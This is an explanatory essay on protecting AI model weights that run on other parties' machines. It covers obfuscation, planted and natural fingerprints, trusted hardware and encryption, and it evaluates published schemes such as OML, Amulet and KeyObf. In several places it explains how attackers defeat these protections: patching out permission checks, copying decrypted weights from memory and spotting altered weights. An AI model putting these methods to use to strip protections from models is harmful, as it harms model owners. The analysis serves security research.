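# Obfuscation, fingerprinting, trusted hardware and cryptography as ways to protect AI models

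## The problem of protecting a model that runs on someone else's machine

AI model protection is a developer's attempt to keep control of a model that runs on other people's computers. The developer may want to charge for every use or forbid some uses, and in either case wants to prevent copying. Four kinds of technique offer some protection. Obfuscation rewrites a program or its contents so that it works as before but is hard to understand or copy. Fingerprinting plants secret question-and-answer pairs in a model so that the developer can recognise it later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Cryptography, chiefly fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it.

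A modern AI model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its layers and operations, and weights, which are the numbers set by training. The file that stores the weights is what needs protecting. Running the trained model is called inference. The machine turns a question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of one layer, passes the result to the next layer, and repeats this until it produces an answer. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying one takes almost none. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has the weights in usable form can run the model without limit, change it or pass it on.

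The problem involves three parties. The owner made the model and wants to control its use, the host runs it on its own machine, and the user supplies the questions and data. One organisation may fill two of these roles. For example, a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on its own servers for its own doctors is both host and user, whereas a company that runs somebody else's model behind a public chatbot is a host with many users.

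### Closed and open release

Most owners avoid this problem by hosting the model themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that people reach only through the developer's interface. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. Because the weights stay on servers the owner controls, the owner can count every query, bill for it and cut off customers who break the rules.

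Under this arrangement, every question and attached document goes to a computer that the owner controls, and the user cannot check whether today's answers come from the same model as yesterday's. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that these companies had limited their use of advanced models for fear of exposing intellectual property. Some large customers now insist that the provider retain none of their data, or that the model run on servers with no outside connection.

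The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, run it in private, study it and adapt it, but the owner loses control of it. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and people can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The owner is left with only the licence for protection. Under Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, a company with more than 700 million monthly users has no rights unless Meta expressly grants them. But Meta can enforce this clause only if it can recognise models derived from Llama, as *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) notes.

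*OML*, which stands for open, monetizable and loyal, proposes a middle path. A model is open in this sense if people can download it and run it locally, monetizable if the owner can charge for its use, and loyal if it works only as the owner authorises. Cheng (2025), in slides for *OML*, distinguishes this from open weights because everyone may have the specially formatted file, but it gives good answers only with permission. He also notes that an owner who hands over plain weights can charge once for the whole model, while an owner who controls each use can charge by the question.

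Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a middle path between closed services and open weights may be unnecessary. Customers who want convenience already have closed services, and those who want to inspect and adapt a model already have open weights. Audits and licensing rules might restrain misuse without special technology. Cheng and colleagues reply that closed services concentrate power in a few companies, and that open release often fails to pay for a model's training.

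Demand from buyers is better evidence of a need. The customers in Haslam's article want to use a leading model without their data leaving the premises, and sellers have begun to respond. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon's cloud division is making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside customers' own data centres, for organisations with strict rules on where their data may go. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* illustrates the resulting conflict with an imagined enterprise that wants to query its confidential records. The enterprise wants to keep the records and the computation on its own machines, while the model's provider wants only an approved program to be able to use the weights. Both demands are reasonable, but the same machine must process the records and the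 weights while keeping each party's secret from the other.

Tools for protecting a model on someone else's machine are still at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE that ties model weights to hardware chosen by the model's owner. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

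### A lock that the host can delete

To see why the problem is hard, suppose an owner ships a program that contains the complete model and a few lines of code that demand a permission token before the model runs. Each token is a code that authorises one use of the model on one particular input. The owner makes tokens with a digital signature scheme, a standard cryptographic tool that has two matching keys. The owner keeps the secret key, which produces signatures, and puts the public key, which can only check them, in the program.

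A host who wants to put question *x* to the model first sends the owner an encoded form of the question, written *h(x)*. The owner records the use, charges for it, signs *h(x)* with the secret key and sends back the signature. The program then checks that the signature matches the question. If *M* stands for the original model and *p* for the token, the whole lock amounts to one rule:

> If Verify(*h(x)*, *p*) succeeds, output *M(x)*; otherwise output nothing.

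The cryptography in this design is sound. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, and a signature for one question is not valid for another. If the program ran on the owner's server, the lock would work, because customers could not access the code.

The lock does not protect the model on the host's machine, because the host has white-box access, which is the ability to read and alter everything the machine stores and computes as well as see the model's answers. With standard tools for analysing programs, a competent engineer can find the instruction that stops the program after a failed check and overwrite it. The engineer can also replace the checking routine with one that always reports success, or ignore the program, copy the weights out of the file and load them into ordinary inference software. Each method gives the host an unprotected model that, according to Cheng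 and colleagues, the owner can no longer track or earn money from. A longer key or a better signature scheme would not help, because the attacker does not need to forge anything.

Encrypting the model file on disk gives little protection. An ordinary processor multiplies unencrypted numbers, so the program must decrypt the weights before using them, and the decryption key must be on the same machine. A host who can read the machine's memory can copy the weights once they are decrypted.

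The four families of technique address this difficulty differently. Obfuscation leaves the check and the weights on the host's machine and is meant to make them too intertwined to separate. A TEE performs decryption in a closed-off part of the machine that the host cannot inspect. FHE lets the processor compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Fingerprinting lets the owner identify a misused copy afterwards but does not prevent the misuse.

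### What a working lock would have to achieve

Cheng and colleagues turn the failure of the simple lock into a specification. The owner converts the original model *M* into a protected version, here written *M′*, which anyone may download. For each input *x* the owner computes a token

> *p* = σ(*h(x)*, *k*)

where *k* is the owner's secret key and σ is the rule for making tokens. The protected model takes the input and the token together. When the token is valid, its answer must be nearly the same as the original's:

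> *d*(*M′(x, p)*, *M(x)*) ≤ ε

Here *d*, chosen to suit the task, measures how far apart two answers are, and ε is a small tolerance. When the token is missing or wrong, the answer must be poor. The protected version must also not need much more computation than the original, or honest customers would have no reason to accept it.

The specification requires only that the model answer poorly without a token, so the model need not refuse. A refusal implies a distinct point where the program stops, which is what the engineer in the earlier example looked for. If a bad token instead spoils the arithmetic, the check can be part of the model's own calculations. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that a designer must "deeply entangle" the model's computation with the verification.

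These conditions describe honest use. To describe resistance to attack, Cheng and colleagues define security as cryptographers do, as a game that an adversary should almost never win. The adversary has the complete file *M′* and can examine it freely. The adversary may also act as a paying customer and collect genuine tokens for *N* inputs, and then has a limited computing time *t* to attack. The specification sets two goals against this adversary.

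A scheme is **resistant to extraction** if every adversary within the limits *t* and *N* has only a negligible chance of producing a model that behaves like *M* and needs no tokens. The adversary may use any method, including cutting out the check or rebuilding the model from the file and the purchased answers.

**Resistance to forged tokens** concerns an adversary who leaves the protection in place and tries to make a working token. In the game, the adversary is given a fresh input, for which it has never bought a token, and must produce one. It succeeds if *M′* then gives nearly the answer that *M* would have given. The forged token need not be identical to the owner's, since any string that gets a good answer from the model defeats the protection. An adversary might forge a token by recovering the key *k*, finding a flaw in the rule σ, or training a second model on the tokens already bought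 to imitate the owner's.

A scheme must resist both forgery and extraction, and resisting one does not guarantee resisting the other. The simple signature lock resists forgery as well as any scheme could, but fails completely against extraction. Cheng describes the opposite weakness in models that learn the lock during training. An attacker would struggle to find and remove the learned check, because nobody understands in detail how neural networks work. But training adjusts a model gradually, so it cannot teach the model to recognise an all-or-nothing code such as a signature. It can teach the model to respond to a smoothly varying signal, which an attacker can approximate.

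The definition includes the limit *N* because the buyer also learns something about the model from every honest purchase. Cheng's slides give one theorem that unlimited authorised answers are enough to reconstruct what the model does, and another that a sufficiently strong form of program hiding would make the ideal lock possible.

The specification uses two standards for how much security is enough. The formal definitions require the adversary's chance of success to be negligible, which is the standard for encrypting bank transfers. The surrounding discussion also accepts a weaker standard, that an attack should cost far more than the attacker stands to gain. The two may be equivalent in practice for a model of modest value, but they are not for a frontier model, because a rival company or a government could spend a great deal on an attack and still come out ahead. A claim that a method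 "protects" a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the method meets and against whom.

### Blocking misuse and catching it later

The specification so far covers only control before use, in which the model does not work without permission. Owners may instead settle for control after use, in which the model works for anyone who holds it and the owner tries to detect and punish violations. A railway does the same when it replaces ticket barriers with inspectors who fine passengers without tickets.

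Fingerprinting lets a model's owner detect unauthorized use after it happens. In OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, a host signs an agreement to get permission for every question put to the model and pays a deposit. The host then receives a copy of the model that gives telltale answers to its own set of secret questions. Testers posing as ordinary users occasionally ask one of these questions. If the telltale answer comes back and the records show no permission for that question, the host can lose the deposit. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security".

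By the paper's own definitions, OML 1.0 meets neither of the two security goals, and it is not designed to. The host has the working weights, and the model answers normally without a token. Cheng's slides label OML 1.0 an instantiation "without loyalty" and list among its weaknesses that an owner cannot revoke a host's access after granting it.

How much this matters depends on what the owner fears. For unpaid use, a penalty after the fact may work tolerably well if detection is likely and the deposit is large enough, because money can compensate for a financial loss. If the owner fears that somebody will use the model to cause serious harm, a fine comes too late, and Cheng argues that in high-risk settings the owner cannot tolerate even one harmful response. This argument is persuasive, but it does not show that control before use would prevent the harm. A permission token shows that the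 owner approved a request. To refuse dangerous requests, the owner would also have to know what was being asked, and users who run a model at home to keep their questions private may not want to say.

### Four properties that users value

The owner's side of the bargain is only half of it. Users like open-weight models for reasons that a protective measure can easily destroy, and Cheng and colleagues reduce these reasons to four properties:

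- **Transparency:** anyone can read the original architecture and weights.
- **Locality:** users can hold the model on their own premises and deploy it without relying on a central party.
- **Mutability:** users can change the architecture or the weights and get different results.
- **Privacy:** users keep full control of their own data.

An ordinary open-weight release can offer all four. The table shows how Cheng and colleagues judge the protected alternatives, along with their ratings for each method's security and extra computation.

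| Method | Control acts | Security | Extra computation | Transparent | Local | Mutable | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Before use | Low | Negligible | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fingerprinting | After use | Medium low | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner bills for use |
| TEEs | Before use | High, given trust in the hardware | Moderate | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
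| Cryptography | Before use | Very high | Very high | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Fingerprinting easily scores best in this table, with all four properties when nobody bills for use. Some of its lead follows from the definition of transparency, which requires that anyone can read the original weights. The other three methods exist to prevent that, so none of them could have earned a "yes" in that column. The table also gives no credit for keeping the weights secret, except in the security column. An owner who cares mainly about theft would give priority to the columns on the left and prefer cryptography or trusted hardware, while a user who wants to study and adapt a model would give priority to those on the right and prefer fingerprinting.

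Several entries are less certain than a plain "yes" or "no" suggests. A model may not count as local, in the sense of not relying on a central party, if its host must ask the owner for a token before every question. The "yes" for mutability under TEEs and cryptography leaves unclear what kind of change users can make to weights they cannot read. Another table in the same appendix gives partly different answers on privacy. The entries are best treated as hypotheses to test against the attacks and products that researchers and companies have since made public.

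The paper's authors also have a stake in the outcome. Six of the twelve give an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, and Cheng's slides record that the text first appeared in September 2024 as the research whitepaper of "the Crypto-AI startup Sentient". It was later accepted at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Sentient promotes fingerprinting in particular. Three of the authors, Pramod Viswanath, Sewoong Oh and Himanshu Tyagi, presented the case for OML and its first version at a symposium that *OML and the Sentient Protocol* describes, and a follow-up paper, *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), points readers to a software library for planting fingerprints. The method rated best from users' point of view is therefore the one that the authors' own organisation had chosen to build, which is a reason to check the ratings. On security, however, the paper rates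 that method below both trusted hardware and cryptography.

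## The case for obfuscation: make copying cost more than it is worth

Supporters of obfuscation argue that nobody will steal a model if breaking the protection costs more than the model is worth. They do not promise to make theft impossible.

Software-only obfuscation runs on ordinary processors, works on existing models and lets users keep their data on their own machines. Cheng and colleagues say it is ready for immediate use and adds almost no computation, although a table in their appendix lists a "larger overhead" that grows with the degree of obfuscation. They concede that a dedicated team will eventually break any such protection, but a delay may be enough for an owner who replaces the model every few months.

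A thief has to remove the obfuscation only once and can then copy the model for almost nothing. Obfuscation therefore has to cost more to remove than the model is worth in total to everyone who might buy or share a copy.

### Scrambling the program

An attacker can read a program's code without running it, which is static analysis, or run the program and watch its memory and instructions, which is dynamic analysis. Cheng and colleagues list four kinds of software obfuscation that make this work harder:

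- **Layout obfuscation** removes comments and replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones.
- **Control-flow obfuscation** disguises the order in which the program does things. It may add false branches, or cut the program into small blocks that a central routine runs in the right order.
- **Data obfuscation** stores values in encrypted or interleaved form.
- **Code virtualization** translates parts of the program into an invented instruction set. An analyst has to work out what the new instructions mean before reading the program itself.

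Some of these changes disappear when a compiler turns the source code into machine code, so developers often obfuscate the compiled program as well.

Similar techniques exist for model files. A developer can give each operation a random name, record false layer sizes, add connections that have no effect, and move the weights out of the model file into compiled code. These changes defeat many tools that read files, but the program must still use the weights when it runs. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ModelObfuscator, an earlier tool that makes several of these changes, and extracted 97.76% of the weights with a dynamic analysis tool.

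### Weaving the permission check into the network

The simple lock described earlier fails because an engineer can find the permission check and delete it. Cheng and colleagues propose spreading the effect of the check through the network's own arithmetic. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces every negative number with zero:

> ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)

The protected model uses a slightly different function:

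> max(*x*, 1 − *v*)

Here *v* is 1 if the permission token is valid and 0 otherwise. With a valid token, the function is the ordinary ReLU. With an invalid token, every number below 1 becomes 1, and the errors spread through the later layers. The developer also turns *v* into a vector and multiplies the output of some layers by it, then obfuscates and compiles the whole program.

Every altered function in this design depends on the same value *v*, so an attacker who finds where the program computes *v* can set it permanently to 1 and run the whole model without a token. The woven check is therefore only as strong as the scrambling that hides this calculation. Cheng and colleagues recognise that an attacker could force the check to succeed, but their experiments cover fingerprinting, not this construction.

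### Disguising the weights

Another approach, partitioned inference, focuses on the weights and does use special hardware. Many phones and laptops have a TEE, but it is usually too small and slow to run a large model. The TEE therefore runs only small secret steps, while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy multiplication with disguised weights.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the common pattern in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The TEE disguises a layer's weight matrix *W* as another matrix, *W̃*, and gives *W̃* to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input *X* by *W̃*, and the TEE recovers the true answer, *XW*, from the result.

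A small example uses the weights *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input (1, 1). The true answer is the sum of each column, (4, 6). To disguise the weights, the TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps the columns:

> [[1, 2], [3, 4]] → [[2, 10], [6, 20]] → [[10, 2], [20, 6]]

The GPU receives only the last matrix and returns (30, 8). The TEE swaps the two numbers to get (8, 30), then divides by 2 and 5 to get (4, 6).

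Swapping columns is called permutation, and multiplying them is called scaling. Other schemes add a mask, a second matrix of secret numbers, to the weights. Suppose the weights are [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input is (1, 1), so the correct output is (4, 6). A sparse mask changes only a few entries. If the TEE adds 7 to the top-left weight, the GPU returns (11, 6), and the TEE subtracts 7 from the first number. A low-rank mask changes every entry but follows a simple pattern. For example, the TEE can multiply the column (1, 2) by the row (3, 5) to make the mask [[3, 5], [6, 10]]. The GPU then works with [[4, 7], [9, 14]] and returns (13, 21). The TEE multiplies the input by the column to get 3, multiplies the row by 3 to get the mask's contribution, (9, 15), and subtracts that to recover (4, 6).

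The saving appears only in larger layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for each input, and the TEE's share is much smaller:

| Disguise | How the TEE undoes it | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Puts the results back in order | Copying only |
| Scaling | Divides each result by its secret factor | 1,000 divisions |
| Sparse mask on 1% of weights | Subtracts the effect of the changed weights | 10,000 multiplications |
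| Low-rank mask made from two columns and two rows | Calculates the mask's effect from them and subtracts it | 4,000 multiplications |

A mask of completely random numbers would hide the weights much better. But to remove it, the TEE would have to multiply the user's input by the whole mask, which is as large as the weight matrix, and it cannot do this before the input arrives. That would take as much work as multiplying by the original weights, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work.

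Practical masks are easy to undo because attackers can exploit their simple structure. Zhou and colleagues found that six of seven published schemes used only one of the four disguises. The seventh, ArrowCloak, combined permutation, scaling and a low-rank mask, and their attack worked against it too.

### How well the newer designs perform

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) makes a stolen model useless by changing as few of its weights as possible. A program trained by trial and error chooses which groups of weights to alter, and receives a higher reward the further the model's accuracy falls. A second procedure chooses the new values and keeps them within the model's normal range so that they do not stand out. Because the method alters only weights that were originally close to one common value, the TEE can store that value and a list of positions instead of the original value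 of each altered weight.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues changed 275 of the 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Its accuracy on a set of images in ten categories fell from 93.07% to 10%, no better than guessing. Changing 275 randomly selected weights reduced accuracy only to 91.35%. With the TEE's corrections, the model regained its full accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair another protected classifier, VGG-11, by training it further on a tenth of the original training data. Its accuracy rose from 10.78% to 48.75%, still far below the original 92.39%. But the protection leaves almost all the weights readable, so it depends on the attacker not finding the few that changed. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) warn in *MirageNet* that attackers can find them by looking for irregularities in the sorted weights.

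Many other partitioned designs disguise all the weights but pass data between the GPU and the TEE at every layer, which is slow. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, reduce this to two exchanges per question, one at the start and one at the end. They multiply the input and the weights by random matrices on both sides. If *P*, *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are these secret matrices, the first layer works as follows:

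> (*P X Q*₀)(*Q*₀⁻¹ *W Q*₁) = *P* (*XW*) *Q*₁

*Q*₀ and its inverse cancel out, leaving the right answer disguised by *P* and *Q*₁. The next layer's weights begin with the inverse of *Q*₁, so the calculation can continue on the GPU. The TEE removes the disguise only from the final output, so Amulet can use fully random matrices with little overhead.

Functions such as ReLU complicate this scheme because they act on each number separately, which works on shuffled numbers but gives wrong results on mixtures of them. Before each ReLU, Amulet therefore replaces the mixing with a shuffle and spreads the numbers through a larger matrix of random multiples. Afterwards, it goes back to disguising the numbers by mixing them.

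Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU but was eight to nine times faster than running the whole model in the TEE. The models' classifications did not change. Storage grew by 32% for ResNet-18 and roughly tripled for the larger ResNet-152.

These times don't include generating the random masks, which must be new for each pass through the model. Generating them took about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle. That may suit occasional classification, the task in their tests, but a chatbot runs the model once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

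Mao and colleagues also claim to prove that the disguised model leaks no information about the original weights. This claim is too strong for language models. The proof assumes independent random matrices on the two sides of each layer, but Amulet's attention blocks, which relate the words of a text to one another, use the same matrix *N* on both sides. If a host multiplies two of the disguised matrices in such a block, it gets *N*⁻¹(*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ)*N*, where *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are original weight matrices. This has the same eigenvalues (numbers that partly characterise a matrix) as *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ. The host can therefore learn something about the original weights without entering the TEE, though not enough to reconstruct them.

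Song and colleagues propose KeyObf, a scheme that needs no TEE. It multiplies the weights in certain layers by a secret factor, and a later layer must reverse the change. For example, if the factor is 0.2, the later layer must multiply by 5. KeyObf splits this 5 into two factors, such as 0.25 and 20. The model contains the 0.25, and the user receives the 20 in an encrypted file that only that user's key can open. The owner can add a customer by issuing another key and file, without changing the model.

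Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six image classifiers. Average accuracy barely changed, from 71.39% to 71.38%, but average inference time rose from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds. Nearly all the delay came from the obfuscation itself, since binding it to keys added only 1.3 milliseconds. Together with Amulet's results, this suggests that the delay from stronger obfuscation is not negligible.

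KeyObf also protects models only partially. Song and colleagues could still extract 48.9% of the weights with a dynamic analysis tool. They also simulated an attacker who bypassed the key check and searched for the missing factors. When the model had only ten factors, 2,000 guesses restored its accuracy to 68.2% on average, close to the original 72.61%. With 88 or more factors, the same search failed every time.

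A paying customer poses a more serious problem, because every customer's file contains the same factors and the program must decrypt them before running the model. A customer with white-box access could copy the factors from memory and publish them. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users will not share their keys, and leave protecting the factors on users' machines to future work. KeyObf also authorises each user rather than each question, so the owner cannot use it to charge by the question.

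### Sealing some layers and obfuscating the rest

Cheng and colleagues propose a mixed design called Melange for owners who want stronger protection than software obfuscation but cannot practically apply hardware or cryptographic protection to the whole model. The owner divides the model's layers into two groups. One group runs inside a TEE or on encrypted numbers. The other runs as ordinary software, with permission checks built into its layers and its code obfuscated.

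A thief would have to remove the checks from the obfuscated layers and, without access to the sealed weights, buy many answers from the model to train replacements for the sealed layers. Cheng and colleagues claim that the owner can set a minimum cost of theft through the price of each answer, but this depends on how many answers the thief needs. Sealing more layers should make imitation harder but also slows the model for honest customers. Cheng and colleagues rate the design as ready for immediate use, but list both its security and its extra computation only as "flexible".

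### Obfuscation with a mathematical guarantee

None of the methods described so far comes with a proof that an attacker cannot undo the obfuscation. Cryptographers have long looked for a method that does. The survey chapter *Indistinguishability obfuscation* traces the question of how to hide a program's details back at least to the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography.

Ideally, obfuscation would be "black-box", meaning that someone holding the obfuscated program could learn nothing from its code beyond what they could learn by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The proof uses programs designed to reveal a secret when given their own code as input. Someone who can only query such a program doesn't have its code, so they cannot make it reveal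 the secret. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program can give it its own obfuscated code and get the secret, because that code behaves the same way as the original.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suppose two programs are the same size and always give the same answers. One might calculate (*x* + 1)² and the other *x*² + 2*x* + 1. After obfuscation, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one the developer started with. For years, cryptographers could build iO only on new and doubtful assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021), Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a construction based on four mathematical problems that researchers already had good reason to consider hard.

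Cheng and colleagues present a theorem that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would make their ideal lock possible. The owner writes a program that runs the model if the token is valid and otherwise outputs noise, then obfuscates and publishes the program. The argument that nobody can forge a token is sound. Obfuscation does not change what the program does, so an attacker who gets a good answer to a new question must have produced a valid signature.

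Cheng and colleagues' argument that nobody can extract the model is less convincing. They compare two versions of the locked program that give the same answers, one with a separate check and the other with the check entangled in the model. After obfuscation, nobody can tell the versions apart, so a method that removes the check from one should also work on the other. They treat this as a contradiction, but it is one only if nobody can remove the check from the entangled version, which they do not prove.

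The guarantee is not enough because a method can hide the difference between two programs without hiding what they have in common. Suppose a locked model multiplies its input by 7. One version stores the number 7, and another stores 3 and 4 and adds them. iO hides which version the owner used, but a customer who buys the answer for the input 1 learns the number 7 and can rebuild the model. Real models are much harder to learn from a few answers, and Cheng and colleagues say elsewhere that owners must limit how many answers they sell.

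One way to prove that the published file is useless without tokens is to show that an attacker who has none cannot tell the obfuscated locked model from an obfuscated program that contains no model and always outputs noise. The iO guarantee does not support this proof, because it covers only pairs of programs that give the same answer on every input, and these two differ when the token is valid. Barak and colleagues defined a stronger kind, differing-inputs obfuscation, which would cover this case because finding an input on which the programs differ would require forging a signature. Later research has cast doubt on whether differing-inputs obfuscation can exist for all programs.

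iO does support a more limited conclusion. If any version of the locked program of about the same size resists extraction, the obfuscated version resists it too. Whether such a version exists for a real AI model remains unproved, so Cheng and colleagues' theorem does not follow from iO and secure signatures alone.

iO is also far too slow to use on an AI model. When the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai first appeared, Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, warned that even simple calculations would take days and require enormous programs. Part of its security also rests on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) describe the existence of a quantum-resistant version as the main open question in the field. The current candidates based on lattices, a kind of mathematics that many quantum-resistant systems use, all rely on non-standard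 assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of these.

The Machina iO team at PSE, a research group within the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to make iO practical. Zero Knowledge's introduction to an interview with the team, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, describes truly practical iO as still a long way off. PSE's 2026 roadmap for the project, *Machina iO*, listed the work as 10% complete while its first-quarter tasks were in progress. For the third quarter, PSE planned either to demonstrate iO at practical speed on a program with about 64 bits of input or to estimate the hardware needed to do so. Sixty-four bits can hold eight letters of plain text, while each tiny colour image in the KeyObf tests contains more than 24,000 bits.

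## The case for fingerprinting: publish the weights and catch misuse afterwards

An owner who relies on fingerprinting publishes the weights, so users can read the model, run it on their own machines and change it. The owner then looks for breaches of the licence and penalises those it finds. Most software and music licences work in much the same way, since little except the risk of getting caught stops a buyer from making an extra copy. But a model's owner often sees only a service's answers, and needs a way to show that the service is running the owner's model.

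### Planted and natural fingerprints

The owner trains a planted fingerprint into the model before release, usually as a set of secret questions with unusual answers. A natural fingerprint is a trait the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or a characteristic way of answering. Some researchers call planted fingerprints "watermarks" and use "fingerprint" only for natural ones.

Natural fingerprints have the advantage that an owner can look for them in a model already in circulation, when it is too late to plant a mark (*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, 2026). The same paper warns that unrelated models may answer an ordinary question identically because they have learned the same public facts. *iSeal* (2025) adds that anyone who holds the weights can measure a natural fingerprint and claim to be the owner. A planted fingerprint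 ties the claim to whoever holds the secret.

### How OML 1.0 works

In OML 1.0, testers probe each host's service with secret questions. A host loses its deposit if it gives a telltale answer and the platform that runs the scheme has no record of permission. Cheng and colleagues prepare the model in two steps before release:

1. **Choose the pairs.** In their experiments, a language model wrote a paragraph starting with a random English word. The first 16 tokens became the secret question, and another random word became the answer. Strings of random tokens would disturb the model less, but a host could easily recognise and block them.
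2. **Train the model on the pairs.** The owner fine-tunes the model to reduce three things at once: errors on ordinary tasks, errors on the secret pairs, and forgetting of what the model could do before. One way to limit forgetting is to average the new weights with the original ones during training.

Each host's copy can contain its own pairs, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to the host that received it. But the deposit binds only those who sign. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an open release, in which everyone downloads the same file, from a semi-open one, in which the owner gives each host its own copy. Fingerprints can expose a violation in either case, but after an open release the owner has no deposit to take and must enforce the licence another way, such as through a lawsuit.

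### How many pairs a model can hold

Each pair teaches the model to give an odd answer, and too many pairs make it worse at everything else. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights. With weight averaging, its accuracy on six sets of test questions stayed close to the original model's with up to 1,024 pairs.

Nasery and colleagues, five of whom also worked on OML, later put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability by making the answers less odd. Their method ranks the possible next words, sets aside the most likely ones, which together hold 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three in the ranking. For example, after "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the obvious next word is "in", but the fingerprint answer begins "as enzymes in the body". Because the model already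 gave this continuation some probability, training has to change the weights less. With 1,024 pairs, the model scored 61.1 on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the answers were random words.

The disadvantage is that another model is more likely to give a plausible answer by chance. Nasery and colleagues therefore require several matches before an owner accuses anyone. If *M* is the number of questions, *m* the number of matches required and *k* the number of candidate words for each answer, the chance of a false alarm is at most

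> exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With three candidate words and ten matches out of ten, this is about 1 in 7,000. In tests on six fingerprinted models and 14 others, ten questions were enough to separate the two groups well.

### The chance of catching a host

Ten questions may be enough when a service runs a copied model all the time, because every question then reaches that model. A licensed host that reports most of its uses and hides a few is harder to catch. If α is the share of uses that the host does not report and *n* is the number of probes, Cheng and colleagues give its chance of escaping as

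> (1 − α)ⁿ

If a host hides 5% of its uses, a single probe has a 95% chance of missing the violation. The chance that every probe misses it falls to 60% with ten probes and to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, with 100.

Using fewer probes also requires a larger deposit. If the host saves $10,000 in fees by cheating, a deposit slightly above $10,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average when there are 100 probes. With ten probes, the deposit would have to be about $25,000.

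The formula holds only if each probe has the same independent chance of landing on an unreported use. If a host can recognise probes, it will report those and hide other questions, and the formula no longer gives its chance of escaping. The formula also requires every pair to work. If only 60% of the pairs still produce their telltale answers, the chance of escaping 100 probes rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. Pairs can fail even when the host isn't trying to cheat, because many hosts add standing instructions to every question. Nasery and colleagues found that such instructions cut the share of working pairs from 99% to 55%, although including similar instructions in training restored it to 98.5%.

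Finally, the formula counts one match as proof. A host might answer its unreported questions with a different model, which could give a telltale answer by chance. If the platform waits for three matches before taking the deposit, the host that hides 5% of its uses escapes detection in 100 probes about 12% of the time. Doubling the number of probes cuts this to about 0.2%, so the platform can require three matches if it has enough pairs.

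### Fingerprints without secret pairs

Two newer designs don't use fixed pairs. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) takes a natural fingerprint from the weights. A thief can rewrite the weights without changing the model's answers, so comparing two weight files number by number is not enough. For example, a language model's attention blocks multiply two weight matrices, the query matrix *W*_Q and the key matrix *W*_K. A thief could double every number in one and halve every number in the other without changing their product.

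SELF therefore measures the products, taking the 256 largest singular values of *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ from each of the model's first eight layers (ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped). Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and shuffling the rows or columns does not change them. SELF also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. It then puts each list on a common scale and adds up the differences between the two models' lists to get a distance.

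In the main test, versions of the same model were less than 21 apart and unrelated models more than 34 apart. Zhang and colleagues set the dividing line at 24 and reported 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. They chose 24 because it gave the best result on that same benchmark, so the figure is slightly inflated, but any line between 22 and 26 gave more than 99%. One version of Llama 2 with many of its weights removed had a distance of 23.25, just under the line.

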